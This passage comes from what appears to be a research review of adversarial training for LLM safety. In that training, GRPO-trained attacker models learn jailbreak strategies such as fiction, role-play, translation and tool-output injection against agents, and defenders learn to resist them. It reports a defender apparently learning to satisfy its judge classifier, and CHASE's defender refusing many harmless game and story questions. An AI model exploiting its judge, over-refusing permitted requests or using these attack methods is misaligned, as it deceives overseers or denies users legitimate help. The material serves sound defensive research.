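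In one run, a 14-billion-parameter attacker did well at first. After seven or eight switches, the defender's replies became safer and the attacker's reward fell, until neither side improved. Bullwinkel and colleagues call this an equilibrium, though a plateau could also mean that the attacker had stopped finding new attacks. They keep the version of the defender from when the attack reward levels off, because they expect further training to overfit it to the attacker's narrow range of strategies.

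### Two versions of the results

The first version of the AdvGRPO paper and its October 2026 revision describe very different defenders. The table shows attack success rates (ASRs) for the defender trained against the 14-billion-parameter attacker, and the share of XSTest's safe questions that it answered. The figures for the untrained model come from the first version.

| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | XSTest, answered |
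|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 23.7% | 95.6% |
| First version | 1.5% | 9.1% | 4.0% | 0.5% | 91.6% |
| October revision | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 1.7% | 93.6% |

The revised defender is still far safer than the untrained model, and it answers slightly more of XSTest's questions than the first defender did. But its ASR is six times as high as the first defender's on DAN and more than twice as high on WildJailbreak. The comparison with AdvGame also changes. Bullwinkel and colleagues took AdvGame's ASR figures (4.7%, 8.5%, 10.3% and 1.2%) from Paulus and colleagues' paper. The revised AdvGRPO defender ties with AdvGame on HarmBench and does worse on the other three benchmarks, though it answers more of XSTest's questions than AdvGame, which is listed at 81.2%.

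In the first version, training reduced the share of WildJailbreak's harmless jailbreak-style prompts that the defender answered from 99.2% to 69.6%, though the increase in refusals looks small on XSTest. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest the drop on WildJailbreak occurred because the harmless requests in training were all plain, with none that looked like attacks.

### What three seeds can settle

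Each defender in the main results comes from a single training run. For the revision, Bullwinkel and colleagues removed parts of the method and ran each version with three random seeds. The ASR on WildJailbreak was 21.8 ± 5.4% with the full method, 30.4 ± 14.9% without GDPO and 32.1 ± 16.9% without the attacker's head start.

The full method does better on these averages, but three runs are too few to establish that it is better. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the standard error is about 9 points for the 8.6-point difference for GDPO and about 10 points for the 10.3-point difference for the head start. Even for the full method alone, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 35%.

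The full method's results also varied less between seeds, which might matter more to a developer who can train only once. This too could be chance, because if results are normally distributed, an equally variable method would look at least this much more variable in roughly one in ten comparisons with three results per method.

In the revision's ablation, "all variants produce stable training runs", including one in which the attacker and defender switched after every step instead of every ten. GRPO was therefore already stable in this setting without GDPO, without the head start and without the longer phases, though those additions may improve the defender or make results more consistent. By contrast, the abstract of the first version described AdvGRPO as a framework that "makes GRPO viable" for co-training through detailed rewards and separate normalisation.

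GRPO normalises each group separately, so a general rise or fall in rewards does not affect the scale of the advantages within a mixed group. This counts against Bullwinkel and colleagues' suggestion that ordinary GRPO becomes unstable because rewards keep shifting as both models change, which distorts the size of the advantages.

### MAGIC: a trained attacker reduces refusals

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, ICML 2026) also alternates GRPO updates between two separate models, with a simpler reward. In the defender's phase, the attacker rewrites each request once and the defender writes a group of replies. In the attacker's phase, the attacker writes a group of rewrites and the defender answers each one.

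The classifier Qwen3Guard labels each reply for harm and refusal. The defender gains or loses a fixed amount for each label, and the attacker receives the negative of the defender's reward plus a small reward for correct formatting. This makes the game essentially zero-sum, like Self-RedTeam's.

Wen and colleagues' main addition was to fine-tune the attacker before co-training, because an ordinary Llama model often refused to rewrite harmful requests. They used examples of 20 rewriting strategies, with reasoning supplied by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. During co-training, the attacker began to combine strategies that the examples had shown only separately, such as role-play and translation.

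Wen and colleagues also prove a stronger safety result than the one for Self-RedTeam. Their equilibrium requires the defender to respond optimally to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. If a safe refusal always earns at least zero, an optimal defender never gives a reply that earns less than zero. Every reply it might sample is therefore safe.

This closes the earlier gap for sampled replies, but the proof omits the KL penalty that MAGIC uses in training. As the derivation of DPO showed, that penalty makes the optimal policy give a nonzero probability to every reply the reference model could produce, including unsafe replies.

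For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, MAGIC cut the ASR from 70.1% to 19.8% on WildJailbreak and from 32.7% to 4.3% on DAN. The model still answered 96.8% of harmless jailbreak-style prompts and 94.5% of XSTest's safe questions. The 14-billion-parameter model reached a lower ASR on WildJailbreak, 7.6%, but lost more helpfulness. It answered 88.8% of XSTest's safe questions, down from 93.6%, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 38.1% to 31.0%.

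Qwen3Guard was the judge in both training and the main tests, which probably makes these results look better than they are. On HarmBench's plain requests, the 7-billion-parameter model's ASR fell from 25.0% before training to 1.9% after, as judged by Qwen3Guard. When GPT-4o judged replies to what appear to be the same requests, the ASR fell from 25.6% to 13.4%. The two judges' figures differ substantially only after training, so the defender may have learned to write replies that Qwen3Guard accepts as well as to be safer.

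Attacks that search for a successful wording also remained effective. With GPT-4o as the judge, training lowered PAIR's success rate from 44.4% to 25.3% and that of AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated attack that Wen and colleagues did not use in training, from 75.0% to 54.7%. The multi-turn attack X-Teaming succeeded on 94.9% of goals before training and 85.4% after.

An ablation on the same Qwen model shows what training the attacker contributed.

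| Attacker used in training | WildJailbreak ASR | Harmless jailbreak-style prompts answered | XSTest, answered | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, plain requests only | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% | 34.5% |
| Ordinary model, no preparation | 8.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 28.2% |
| Prepared, then frozen | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% | 23.5% |
| Prepared and co-trained | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% | 33.2% |

The co-trained defender had the highest ASR of the four, but it answered the largest share of harmless jailbreak-style prompts. It also answered more of XSTest's safe questions, and stayed more useful, than the two defenders trained against an unprepared or frozen attacker. The zero-sum reward may explain this. The attacker also rewrites harmless requests, and it earns reward when the defender wrongly refuses them. As the attacker improves, the defender practises on the harmless prompts it finds hardest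 to recognise.

### CHASE: GRPO finds refusals and fine-tuning makes them reliable

*CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) trains the two models in long separate stages. First, a 14-billion-parameter attacker learns through GRPO to rewrite harmful requests, without seeing any existing jailbreaks. Its reward is the product of two scores, one for getting a specific and convincing answer and one for how well that answer fulfils the original request. The defender, Llama 3.1 8B, then trains on about 800 plain harmful requests and about 800 rewrites that had worked against it.

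The defender's GRPO reward is 0 for complying and between 0.55 and 1 for refusing, depending on how well the defender explains the refusal and points the user to something constructive. This reward has the problem of uniform groups, because the untrained defender complied with every successful rewrite.

Markasserithodi and colleagues say that the plain requests also give almost no signal, since the model refuses nearly all of them. This seems wrong for their reward, which scores refusals by quality. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so even small differences in score produce full-sized advantages. The resulting signal teaches the model to write better refusals rather than to refuse more often.

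GRPO still raised the refusal rate on the successful rewrites from 0% to 48%. To make these refusals consistent, Markasserithodi and colleagues sampled many replies from the partly trained defender and kept the best refusal for each rewrite. If the defender never refused a rewrite, another model wrote the refusal. They then fine-tuned the defender on these refusals, on refusals of plain harmful requests, and on helpful answers from Alpaca, a dataset of everyday instructions. The final defender's robustness therefore comes from both GRPO and supervised fine-tuning.

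The main test uses the StrongREJECT score, which is 0 for a refusal and otherwise rises towards 1 as the harmful answer becomes more specific and convincing. Across five kinds of attack that CHASE had not used in training, the average score fell from 0.479 to 0.272, a reduction of 43.2%. On requests from JailbreakBench, a set of harmful behaviours, the score fell by 75% under AutoDAN but by only 20% under PAIR. Translating the requests into less common languages became slightly more effective as an attack, and the score rose from 0.040 to 0.115.

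Markasserithodi and colleagues also trained a defender the same way on attacks from PAIR. This defender did much better against PAIR, with reductions of 87% and 72% on the two sets of test requests, but its average reduction was only 28.6%. This is good evidence that training on the attacker's varied rewrites produced a more general defence than training on PAIR's attacks.

The 43.2% reduction comes from a single cycle, however, so the attacker had not yet adapted to the trained defender. After two more cycles the reduction reached 76.0%. Over the three cycles, the attacker's raw success rate rose from 51% to 76%, while its average StrongREJECT score fell from 0.47 to 0.22. The defender refused less often, but its replies contained much less of the harmful content requested. Judged by the raw success rate alone, the defender would have seemed to be getting worse.

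Of the five projects, CHASE has the worst problem with refusing harmless requests. Its defender refused none of 100 ordinary Alpaca instructions, and the abstract's claim of no false refusals on harmless prompts is true of that set. On XSTest, however, the defender answered only 44.4% of the safe questions. It answered 96% of those about public figures' privacy but 8% of those with a safe context, such as a game or a story. Its score on MT-Bench, which rates conversation out of ten, also fell from 7.42 to 5.50.

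Markasserithodi and colleagues defend the refusals by arguing that most jailbreaks use fiction or role-play. That may justify extra caution with some fictional requests, but XSTest's questions are harmless, and refusing fiction does not explain the lower MT-Bench scores in mathematics and science. The results for the second and third cycles cover only attacks, so the 76.0% reduction may have come with even more refusals.

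### Tree search: reusing what the search learned

An attacker trained with GRPO usually writes an attack in one go. In *From Strategy Search to Policy Learning*, Li and Song (2027) instead let it build attacks through a series of rewrites. Their method, MACE, is a later version of their ACE-Safety. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a branching set of choices and spends more effort on branches that have scored well. Each branch is a type of rewrite, and the search tries at most 50 rewrites per request, up to eight levels deep.

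The search records how often attacks on a request succeeded and how deep it had to go to find each one. MACE turns these records into a difficulty score,

$$d=1-\frac{S}{N L},$$

where S of N attempts succeeded and L is the depth. It then multiplies positive GRPO advantages by d and the others by 1 − d, and rescales these weights so that they average 1 within the group.

In the earlier example, two of eight outputs succeed and the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58. If 20% of attempts in the search succeeded and the depth was 2, d is 0.9 and the weights are 3 for successes and 1/3 for failures. This changes the advantages to +5.20 and −0.19. They no longer add up to zero, so the update concentrates on repeating rare successes, which counters ordinary GRPO's tendency to give them too little credit. The difficulty score is crude, as Li and Song acknowledge. A rewrite found at depth 8 gets a difficulty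 of 0.875 even if every attempt succeeds.

Each round of MACE also adds two kinds of attack to the new ones on the current defender. Attacks by the newest attacker on the previous defender supply more successes once the current defender stops most attacks. MACE also reuses earlier attacks that still work after the defender's latest update. The models write new outputs for all these prompts, so GRPO doesn't train them on outdated replies.

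Li and Song tested four older models, including Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, against GCG, PAIR and TAP. The average ASR was 65.1% without a defence, 11.9% with the best existing defence and 8.8% with MACE. Each figure averages two measures: the share of replies without a standard refusal phrase and the share that GPT-4o judged harmful. A harmless reply without such a phrase therefore counts as half a success. The final attacker reached an ASR of 17.5% against the final defender, about twice the average for GCG, PAIR and TAP.

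The refusal rate on harmless prompts rose by only about two percentage points, for example from 61.8% to 63.9% for Llama 3. The starting rate was high because the test includes many prompts chosen to provoke needless refusals. Four rounds of training took about 48 GPU-hours for a model of around 7 billion parameters.

Most of MACE's benefit came from finding better attacks and updating the attacker. Replacing the tree search with random rewriting raised the attack success rate (ASR) against the defender by 20.7%, and freezing the attacker raised it by 12.8%. MACE also changes GRPO by weighting advantages by difficulty, but removing those weights raised the ASR by only 3.7%.

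### AgentSafeEvo: attacking agents that use tools

*AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies co-training to agents, using GRPO to update the attacker and the defender in the same step. The attacker builds a whole task, including the user's request, the descriptions of the available tools and the information the tools return. It can plant an injection in any of these, give false information or ask for something harmful. Both models start from Qwen3-8B, and the attacker first learns from about 20,000 example tasks, half of them harmless.

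For each starting scenario, the attacker writes five tasks and the defender attempts each one eight times. The defender gets +1 or −1 for safety and +1 or −1 for whether it completes the legitimate part of the task. Refusing a task that contains legitimate work therefore earns 0, while doing that work safely earns 2. The attacker's reward for a task is the negative of the defender's average reward across the eight attempts.

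This gives the attacker an incentive to write tasks that the defender always fails. Such tasks teach the defender nothing, because all eight attempts get the same reward. Wang and colleagues therefore give each task a weight based on σᵢ, the standard deviation of the defender's eight rewards:

$$w_i=1+\lambda\,\frac{\sigma_i-\bar\sigma}{\max_j|\sigma_j-\bar\sigma|},$$

where σ̄ is the average over the five tasks and λ is 0.5. If the standard deviations are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, the weights are 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25 and 1.5. Both models' advantages are multiplied by these weights.

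This weighting does not always encourage the attacker to write informative tasks. If the defender sometimes succeeds on a task, the attacker may receive less reward for it than for its other tasks, which makes the task's advantage negative. A larger weight then pushes the attacker away from that task more strongly. The weighting reduces the attacker's incentive to write impossible tasks, but it doesn't directly reward useful ones.

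The table compares the untrained agent with agents trained against either a frozen attacker or a co-trained one. The first three rows measure attacks and the last three measure completed tasks.

| Test | Untrained | Frozen attacker | AgentSafeEvo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench, ASR | 49.1% | 31.0% | 17.8% |
| MCP Security Bench, ASR | 60.4% | 38.6% | 31.3% |
| AgentDojo, ASR | 22.2% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
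| AgentDojo, user tasks completed under attack | 53.6% | 61.4% | 66.5% |
| ALFWorld, household tasks | 30.3% | 30.9% | 43.7% |
| ToolHop, questions that need several tools | 21.8% | 39.4% | 48.0% |

Co-training without the task weights gave an ASR of 22.9% on Agent-SafetyBench, so most of the improvement over training against a frozen attacker comes from updating the attacker. On AgentDojo, co-training hardly changed the ASR. The weights had a mixed effect on safety. Applying them only to the attacker gave an even lower ASR on Agent-SafetyBench, 14.1%, but reduced the ALFWorld score to 29.1%.

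The agent in AgentSafeEvo completed more tasks both with and without attacks, so there is no sign that it became safer by doing less. Harmless tasks made up half of the training scenarios, and the attacker had an incentive to make those difficult too, which may explain the gains on ordinary benchmarks. These tests do not measure refusals of harmless requests that look suspicious, so their results can't be compared directly with those on XSTest.

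The defender remained vulnerable to the attacker it trained with. On 100 scenarios held back from training, the final attacker succeeded 92.6% of the time against the untrained agent and 49.8% of the time against the final defender. The attacker also improved against other models. Co-training raised its success rate from 43.7% to 80.7% against the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, and from 12.3% to 22.5% against GPT-5.

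### Why GRPO was unstable in AdvGame

The five projects differ in most of the features that might have made GRPO stable.

| Method | When the models update | Defender's reward | Attacker's preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGRPO | Alternately, every ten steps | Graded scores | GRPO against a fixed model |
| MAGIC | In alternating phases | Labels for harm and refusal | Fine-tuning on example rewrites |
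| CHASE | In long separate stages | Zero, or a graded score for refusing | None |
| MACE | Separately, after each search | Graded scores | None |
| AgentSafeEvo | In the same step | Labels for safety and completion | Fine-tuning on example tasks |

AgentSafeEvo and AdvGame update both models together, so stable training doesn't require the attacker and defender to take turns. It doesn't require a KL penalty either, since AgentSafeEvo sets the penalty's weight to zero. MAGIC and AgentSafeEvo don't use graded rewards, and only AdvGRPO uses GDPO. These results and AdvGRPO's ablation make it very unlikely that GRPO is inherently unstable when both sides learn.

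The judge is a more likely cause, since its scores rose for a less safe model, which suggests that the policy had learned to exploit it. Scoring replies one at a time does not always lead to such exploitation, since AdvGRPO's judge also scores them that way. However, the judges, their instructions and the models all differed. Nobody has run AdvGame's GRPO version with another project's judge and rewards, which would be the most direct test.

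The two sides of the dispute may also mean different things by stability. Steady training does not guarantee a good defender, because a policy that exploits its judge can also produce a smooth, rising reward curve. AdvGRPO's results suggest the same. Every run without the attacker's head start was stable, but the standard deviation of the ASR on WildJailbreak across seeds was about 17 points.

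## A GRPO attacker against a DPO defender, and the loss of attack variety

A developer can use different update rules for the attacker and the defender. Tava trained the attacker with GRPO and the defender with DPO to find out whether the attacker's messages become more alike during training, a pattern Bullwinkel and colleagues had noticed in AdvGRPO.

### One round of the loop

The attacker is the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and the defender is Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. One round goes as follows:

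1. The attacker writes 16 messages for each of 96 AdvBench goals, which stay the same throughout a run. The current defender answers all 1,536 messages, and the HarmBench classifier decides which attacks succeeded.
2. GRPO updates the attacker, with a reward of 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.
3. The updated attacker writes a fresh set of 1,536 messages, and GRPO updates it again.
4. The trainer turns up to 64 successful attacks into preference pairs. The attack is the input, a short refusal is the preferred output, and the harmful answer is the rejected one.
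5. The trainer adds up to 32 pairs based on harmless requests. Here the original defender's answer is preferred and a refusal is rejected, which discourages over-refusal.
6. DPO makes one pass over these pairs to update the defender.

GRPO suits the attacker because the trainer can't supply in advance a message that will work against the current defender. The attacker has to search for one, and GRPO needs only a verdict on each attempt. For the defender, the trainer already knows roughly what the right reply would have been, so DPO can learn from a single failure by contrasting that reply with the one the defender gave. Training the defender with GRPO would mean sampling a group of replies to each attack and hoping that some were refusals. In CHASE, most of the untrained defender's replies to the successful rewrites complied, so those groups offered little contrast to learn from.

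Training the defender also takes little compute. Each round needs 3,072 attacks, all of them answered and judged, but the defender trains on at most 96 pairs. A refusal and a harmful answer have little in common, so by Razin and colleagues' analysis, training on these pairs should carry a low risk of making the preferred output less likely. In AdvGame, Paulus and colleagues found that GRPO was most unstable in the defender. This is another reason to use DPO there, though a weak one if the judge caused the instability.

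The drawback is that the defender learns only from the attacker's current attacks, so if those attacks become alike, the preference pairs do too.

### Attack Diversity Retention

To measure variety, Tava uses a sentence encoder, a model that turns a text into a vector (its embedding) so that similar texts get similar vectors. The distance between two attacks is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their vectors. After each update, the attacker writes eight attacks for each of 26 AdvBench goals that it never trains on. Let d_b(u) be the average distance between the attacks on goal b after u updates. Attack Diversity Retention (ADR) is

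$$\mathrm{ADR}(u)=\frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)},$$

where d_b(0) comes from the untrained attacker. An ADR of 1 means that the attacks on a given goal are as spread out as they were at the start. In one run the average distance fell from 0.221 to 0.143, which gives an ADR of about 0.64.

Before training, Tava set the criteria for a loss of variety. The ADR and its entire 95% confidence interval had to be below 0.75, and the attacker had to still work, because one that had broken down and repeated the same nonsense would also have a low ADR. To count as working, an attacker had to meet several requirements, including a rise of at least ten percentage points in first-attempt success and no more than 5% invalid attacks.

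### What happened in three runs

The table shows the planned checks after 4, 8 and 12 rounds. First-attempt success is the share of the 26 goals on which the first of the eight attacks worked.

| Run | ADR, round 4 | ADR, round 8 | ADR, round 12 (95% interval) | Length-matched ADR, round 12 | First-attempt success, start → round 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.67 | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) | 0.71 (0.61–0.84) | 4% → 85% |
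| 2 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.61 (0.54–0.68) | 0.68 (0.54–0.751) | 0% → 58% |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) | 0.72 (0.65–0.80) | 0% → 77% |

All three attackers first met the criterion at round 12, although Run 1 missed it at round 8 only because its interval reached 0.754. In two runs, variety rose before declining. It reached an ADR of 1.41 after one update in Run 1 and 1.66 after two updates in Run 2.

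Tava measured attack success against the original Phi-4-mini, not the defender being trained with DPO. This tests the attacker against a fixed target but doesn't show how robust the trained defender became. The training records give a rough indication. Over the last three updates, about 40% of attacks succeeded against the current defender, while first-attempt success against the original averaged 73% at round 12. DPO therefore probably helped, though the two figures come from different goals. The attacker was still improving faster than the defender, since its success rate against the current defender had risen from about 4% to about 40%. The defender refused at most two more of 56 harmless prompts than before.

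Some of the fall in ADR comes from longer attacks. Even before training, longer messages on the same goal tend to have closer embeddings, and by the end of training the average attack was 1.2 to 2.1 times its original length. Comparing only pairs of similar length gives the higher figures in the table's fifth column. Those intervals all lie below 1, so variety still fell, but they all extend above 0.75. The correction is incomplete because the longest of its three length bands has no upper limit, and in Runs 1 and 3 that band came to hold at least 92% of the pairs.

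Figures from Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoFiBreak*, help to interpret an ADR of 0.63 because they can be used to estimate how much the choice of strategy moves an embedding. *CoFiBreak* compared attacks on 50 AdvBench goals, using two lists of strategies and two encoders. For attacks on the same goal, the average distance was 0.35 to 0.45 if the strategies differed and 0.28 to 0.32 if they matched. An attacker that went from always mixing strategies to always using one would thus have an ADR of between 0.71 and 0.81. Tava's uncorrected figures are lower, which suggests that wording or length converged as well as strategy. The comparison is only approximate because Tava's encoder was different.

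Tava also labelled each successful training attack with the nearest of seven strategy families. Hypothetical framing, which includes fiction and thought experiments, rose from 14% of successes in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. At the last update, however, it made up 79% of successes in Run 1 but only 32% in Run 3. Run 3 still used four families regularly, yet it had lost just as much variety by ADR. One possible reason is that ADR compares attacks on the same goal, whereas the family shares pool all goals. An attacker that settles on one approach for each goal, but uses different approaches for different goals, would score low on ADR and still look varied overall.

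### The early stop and the missing comparisons

Tava ended training partly because of budget and partly because the intervals for all three runs were below 0.75 at update 22. Stopping at a favourable moment makes the result look firmer than it is, because ADR fluctuates. In Run 1 it was 0.66 at update 16 and back up to 0.83 at update 18. The final checks used newly sampled attacks, but from the same attackers on the same goals, and 47% to 74% of the texts were identical to those from the preceding checkpoint. Tava also set aside 208 AdvBench and 172 HarmBench goals for a final test but never ran it.

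The evidence that ADR fell is much stronger than the evidence for the exact figures. In all three runs, ADR first dropped below 0.75 between updates 10 and 12, long before the decision to stop, and it correlated strongly and negatively with the number of updates (−0.89 to −0.90).

The experiment cannot show what caused the fall in attack variety, because every run used the same reward, the same adjustments to GRPO and a defender that was learning. A run with a frozen defender would have shown whether co-training contributed, and a run with a reward for variety would have tested a remedy. Tava acknowledges that it includes neither run.

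### Why rewarding success alone narrows the attacks

Suppose an attacker presents 20% of its messages as fiction and 5% as translation requests, and both always work. A group of 16 messages will contain on average 3.2 fiction messages and 0.8 translation requests. Every success in the group has the same advantage, so the fiction messages get four times as much total weight in the update as the translation requests.

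Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, work this out for a simple policy that chooses from a fixed list of outputs, with one adjustable number for each. Take two outputs that both succeed, with probabilities π₁ and π₂. In one step of GRPO with groups of size G, the expected change in their log-ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta\log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2}\right]=\eta\,A_+\,G\,(\pi_1-\pi_2),$$

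where η is the learning rate and A₊ is the advantage of a success. The more common output gains on the rarer one, and the wider the gap, the faster it grows. The reward does nothing to oppose this, because an attacker that always tells the same story scores as well as one that alternates between ten methods. Luck can start the process. When Lochab and colleagues gave all the successful outputs equal probability, GRPO still amplified whichever one it happened to sample most.

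Eventually the rarer method stops appearing. If the attacker produces a translation request 5% of the time, a group of 16 attempts has a 56% chance of including one, but at 0.5% the chance falls to 8%. Lochab and colleagues call this loss irreversible. That is probably too strong for a language model, because a method that has disappeared for one goal can return if it still works for another.

A KL penalty gives only limited protection against this loss of variety. The derivation of DPO showed that the best policy under such a penalty is proportional to π_ref(y | x)e^{r/β}. If two attacks earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays as it was in the reference model, so the penalty preserves any existing imbalance. If one succeeds 85% of the time and the other 80%, a β of 0.005 (Tava's setting) multiplies that ratio by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, even before GRPO rescales the rewards.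 Training moves the policy towards this optimum but stops long before reaching it.

GX-Chen et al. (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, attribute mode collapse to the objective, whichever algorithm optimises it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the collapse to maximising the average reward, which a KL penalty can counteract only if it is carefully tuned. DPO is derived from the same KL-regularised objective, so training the attacker with online DPO instead of GRPO would probably not remove the problem.

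Tava's attackers fit this account only in part, because they did not just repeat what had worked first. Of the untrained attackers' 20 successes, 13 asked for the content in another format, such as a translation or a list, and none used hypothetical framing. Fiction may have worked more often once the attacker could write it well. Or DPO may have taught the defender to refuse the format requests first, which would have pushed the attacker to other approaches. The first explanation is enough in at least one case, since Bullwinkel and colleagues' attacker also settled on fiction while training against GPT-4.1, which never changed.

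### Co-training seems to slow the narrowing

A defender that learns should in principle push its attacker to vary its attacks, because it learns to resist the ones used most often. *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the comparison that Tava lacks. It used GRPO to train an attacker, a defender and a judge in turn, and also trained the attacker alone. Both versions were run with and without a penalty for resembling earlier successful attacks. The variety score is 1 minus the average similarity between attacks, in both embedding and wording. The last two columns give attack success rates against two models of 8 billion parameters.

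| Attacker's training | Variety | Nemotron Nano | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-training and penalty | 0.588 | 85.4% | 6.6% |
| Co-training only | 0.514 | 90.9% | 6.0% |
| Penalty only | 0.156 | 95.1% | 2.8% |
| Neither | 0.004 | 98.2% | 0.2% |

Co-training increased attack variety far more than the penalty did. The attacker trained with neither wrote almost the same message every time, and that message nearly always worked on the weaker model but almost never on the stronger one. A developer who tested the four attackers only on the weaker model would have picked this one as the best.

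Results from other projects also support training against an opponent that learns. Wallace and colleagues found that attackers trained alone were more likely to settle on a single style. Liu, Jiang and colleagues report in Self-RedTeam that attackers trained through self-play wrote more varied attacks than the base model, the opposite of Tava's result.

Most of this is compatible with Tava's result. ADR compares a trained attacker with the same model before training, whereas Tan and colleagues compare trained attackers with one another and give no score for the untrained model. A co-trained attacker can lose over a third of its variety and still keep more than it would have kept against a frozen defender. Self-RedTeam is the exception. It uses a different update rule and a single model as both attacker and defender, and nobody has tested which difference matters.

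### What narrow attacks might do to the defender

Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that a narrow attacker may explain why their defender still failed against 24.0% of DAN prompts. This is plausible, since a defender trained mostly on thriller plots gets little practice against other attacks, but it remains a conjecture because they did not train a second defender on more varied attacks. The first version of their paper reported a failure rate of only 4.0% on DAN for a defender trained by the same general method, so something other than attack variety can clearly change this number a lot.

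CHASE offers indirect evidence on the effect of attack variety. Markasserithodi and colleagues trained one defender on PAIR's attacks, and it fell furthest behind their main defender on the attacks least like PAIR. The comparison doesn't isolate variety, because the two sets of training attacks differed in other ways and nobody measured how varied either was. The researchers also report that the CHASE attacker itself converged on fictional framings.

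On JailbreakBench's standard test, the CHASE defender resisted every plain request and every replayed PAIR or GCG attack, but handwritten role-play templates still succeeded 27.8% of the time. A defender trained mainly on harmful requests framed as fiction may also learn to treat fiction as a warning sign, which would explain why this one refused so many harmless questions about games and stories. If so, training against narrow attacks would make a defender less useful as well as less robust.

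### Adding randomness to the wording

One possible remedy is to reward the attacker for being less predictable. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two methods that act on token-level entropy, the attacker's uncertainty about its next token.

The first was an entropy bonus adapted from Yin and colleagues' work on prompt injection. It applied only to the first five tokens of an attack, where the choice of approach usually becomes apparent, and only when entropy fell below a threshold. A maximum weight of 0.1 kept entropy moderate, but 0.15 made the attacker incoherent. The second method, on-policy entropy-flow optimisation (OPEFO), adds no bonus. It estimates which tokens in an update would raise entropy and which would lower it, then rescales their contributions so that the two effects cancel.

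Each attacker trained for 200 steps against GPT-4.1, then wrote eight attacks for each test goal. The repeated-wording score compares the attacks' phrases with one another, and a lower score is better.

| Measure | No entropy control | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy at the end | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Repeated wording (Self-BLEU) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Average embedding distance | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
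| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |

The bonus made the attacks somewhat more varied but lowered their success rate by ten points. OPEFO changed little, apparently because the two effects were already close to balanced. Bullwinkel and colleagues read the attacks and found that almost all of those from the unmodified and OPEFO attackers were requests for help with a thriller or crime novel. The bonus added requests involving documentaries, screenplays and training courses, which they regard as variants of the same strategy.

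The failure makes sense, because an attacker can vary every noun in a thriller and still write a thriller every time. The same kind of bonus had worked very well for Yin and colleagues, but their attacker could hardly ever beat its defender, so extra randomness helped it find more attacks that worked. Bullwinkel and colleagues' attacker had already found an attack that worked most of the time and had nothing to gain by switching.

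### Rewarding a different strategy

CoFiBreak instead rewards variety directly. Song and colleagues used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write multi-turn attacks, and added two kinds of reward to the one for success.

The coarse reward concerns strategy. A judge labels the strategies in each turn. Let p_{i,k} be strategy k's share of the labels in attack i, and p̄_k its average share across the successful attacks in the group. The reward is

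$$R_i=-\sum_k p_{i,k}\log\bar p_k+\alpha\sum_k p_{i,k}\log p_{i,k},$$

with α = 0.3. The first term is large when an attack uses strategies that are rare in its group, and the second favours attacks that concentrate on few strategies. If seven of eight successful attacks use only fiction and one uses only translation, the second term is zero for all of them. Each fictional attack then earns −log(7/8) ≈ 0.13, and the translation earns −log(1/8) ≈ 2.08.

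The fine reward concerns content, such as personas and output formats. It measures how far an attack's embedding is from the others in its group and from similar attacks earlier in training. Song and colleagues first remove the part of the embedding that identifies the goal, because it would otherwise dominate the comparison. In their tests, changing the goal lowered the similarity between two attacks by 0.28 to 0.37, compared with only 0.07 to 0.13 for changing the strategy.

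An attack can earn either reward only if its success score is above a threshold. Without this condition, the attacker could earn the rewards with original attacks that fail. When Song and colleagues set the threshold to zero in a small test on 30 goals, the variety score rose from 0.26 to 0.32, but first-attempt success fell from 66.7% to 41.3%.

CoFiBreak is most naturally compared with SEMA, the earlier GRPO method whose success reward it uses. The HarmBench results are more informative than the AdvBench results, because most of the AdvBench goals in the evaluation were also in the training data. The success rates below are based on up to ten tries per goal.

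| Attacker | Variety | Llama 3.1 8B (used in training) | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEMA | 0.197 | 98.1% | 24.5% | 23.3% |
| CoFiBreak | 0.363 | 98.1% | 52.8% | 35.2% |

CoFiBreak nearly doubled the variety without lowering its success rate against the model it trained on. Its attacks also worked more often on models it had not trained against, though SEMA did better against GPT-5-mini on AdvBench. The variety score resembles what the fine reward optimises, so some improvement was expected. A separate list of 397 finer strategies provided a better check. For the same number of successful attacks, CoFiBreak used 1.6 to 2.0 times as many of these strategies as SEMA, depending on the target.

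Too much weight on variety makes the attacks less successful. At about twice the weight that Song and colleagues chose, success within five tries fell from 93.3% to 73.3% on the 30 goals. The coarse reward also does not cover methods outside the fixed list of strategies used in training. More importantly for adversarial training, Song and colleagues trained no defender, so it is still unknown whether their varied attacks would produce a more robust one.

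### Training against many defenders

OpenAI's remedy is to train the attacker against more defenders, without changing the reward. In preliminary runs with a single defender, Wallace and colleagues often saw the attacker settle on a narrow class of attacks. Adding defenders, especially ones robust to different attacks, pushed the attacker to look for each one's weakness. They trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen defenders, then tried the attacks it had found for each one on the other eight, and many did not transfer.

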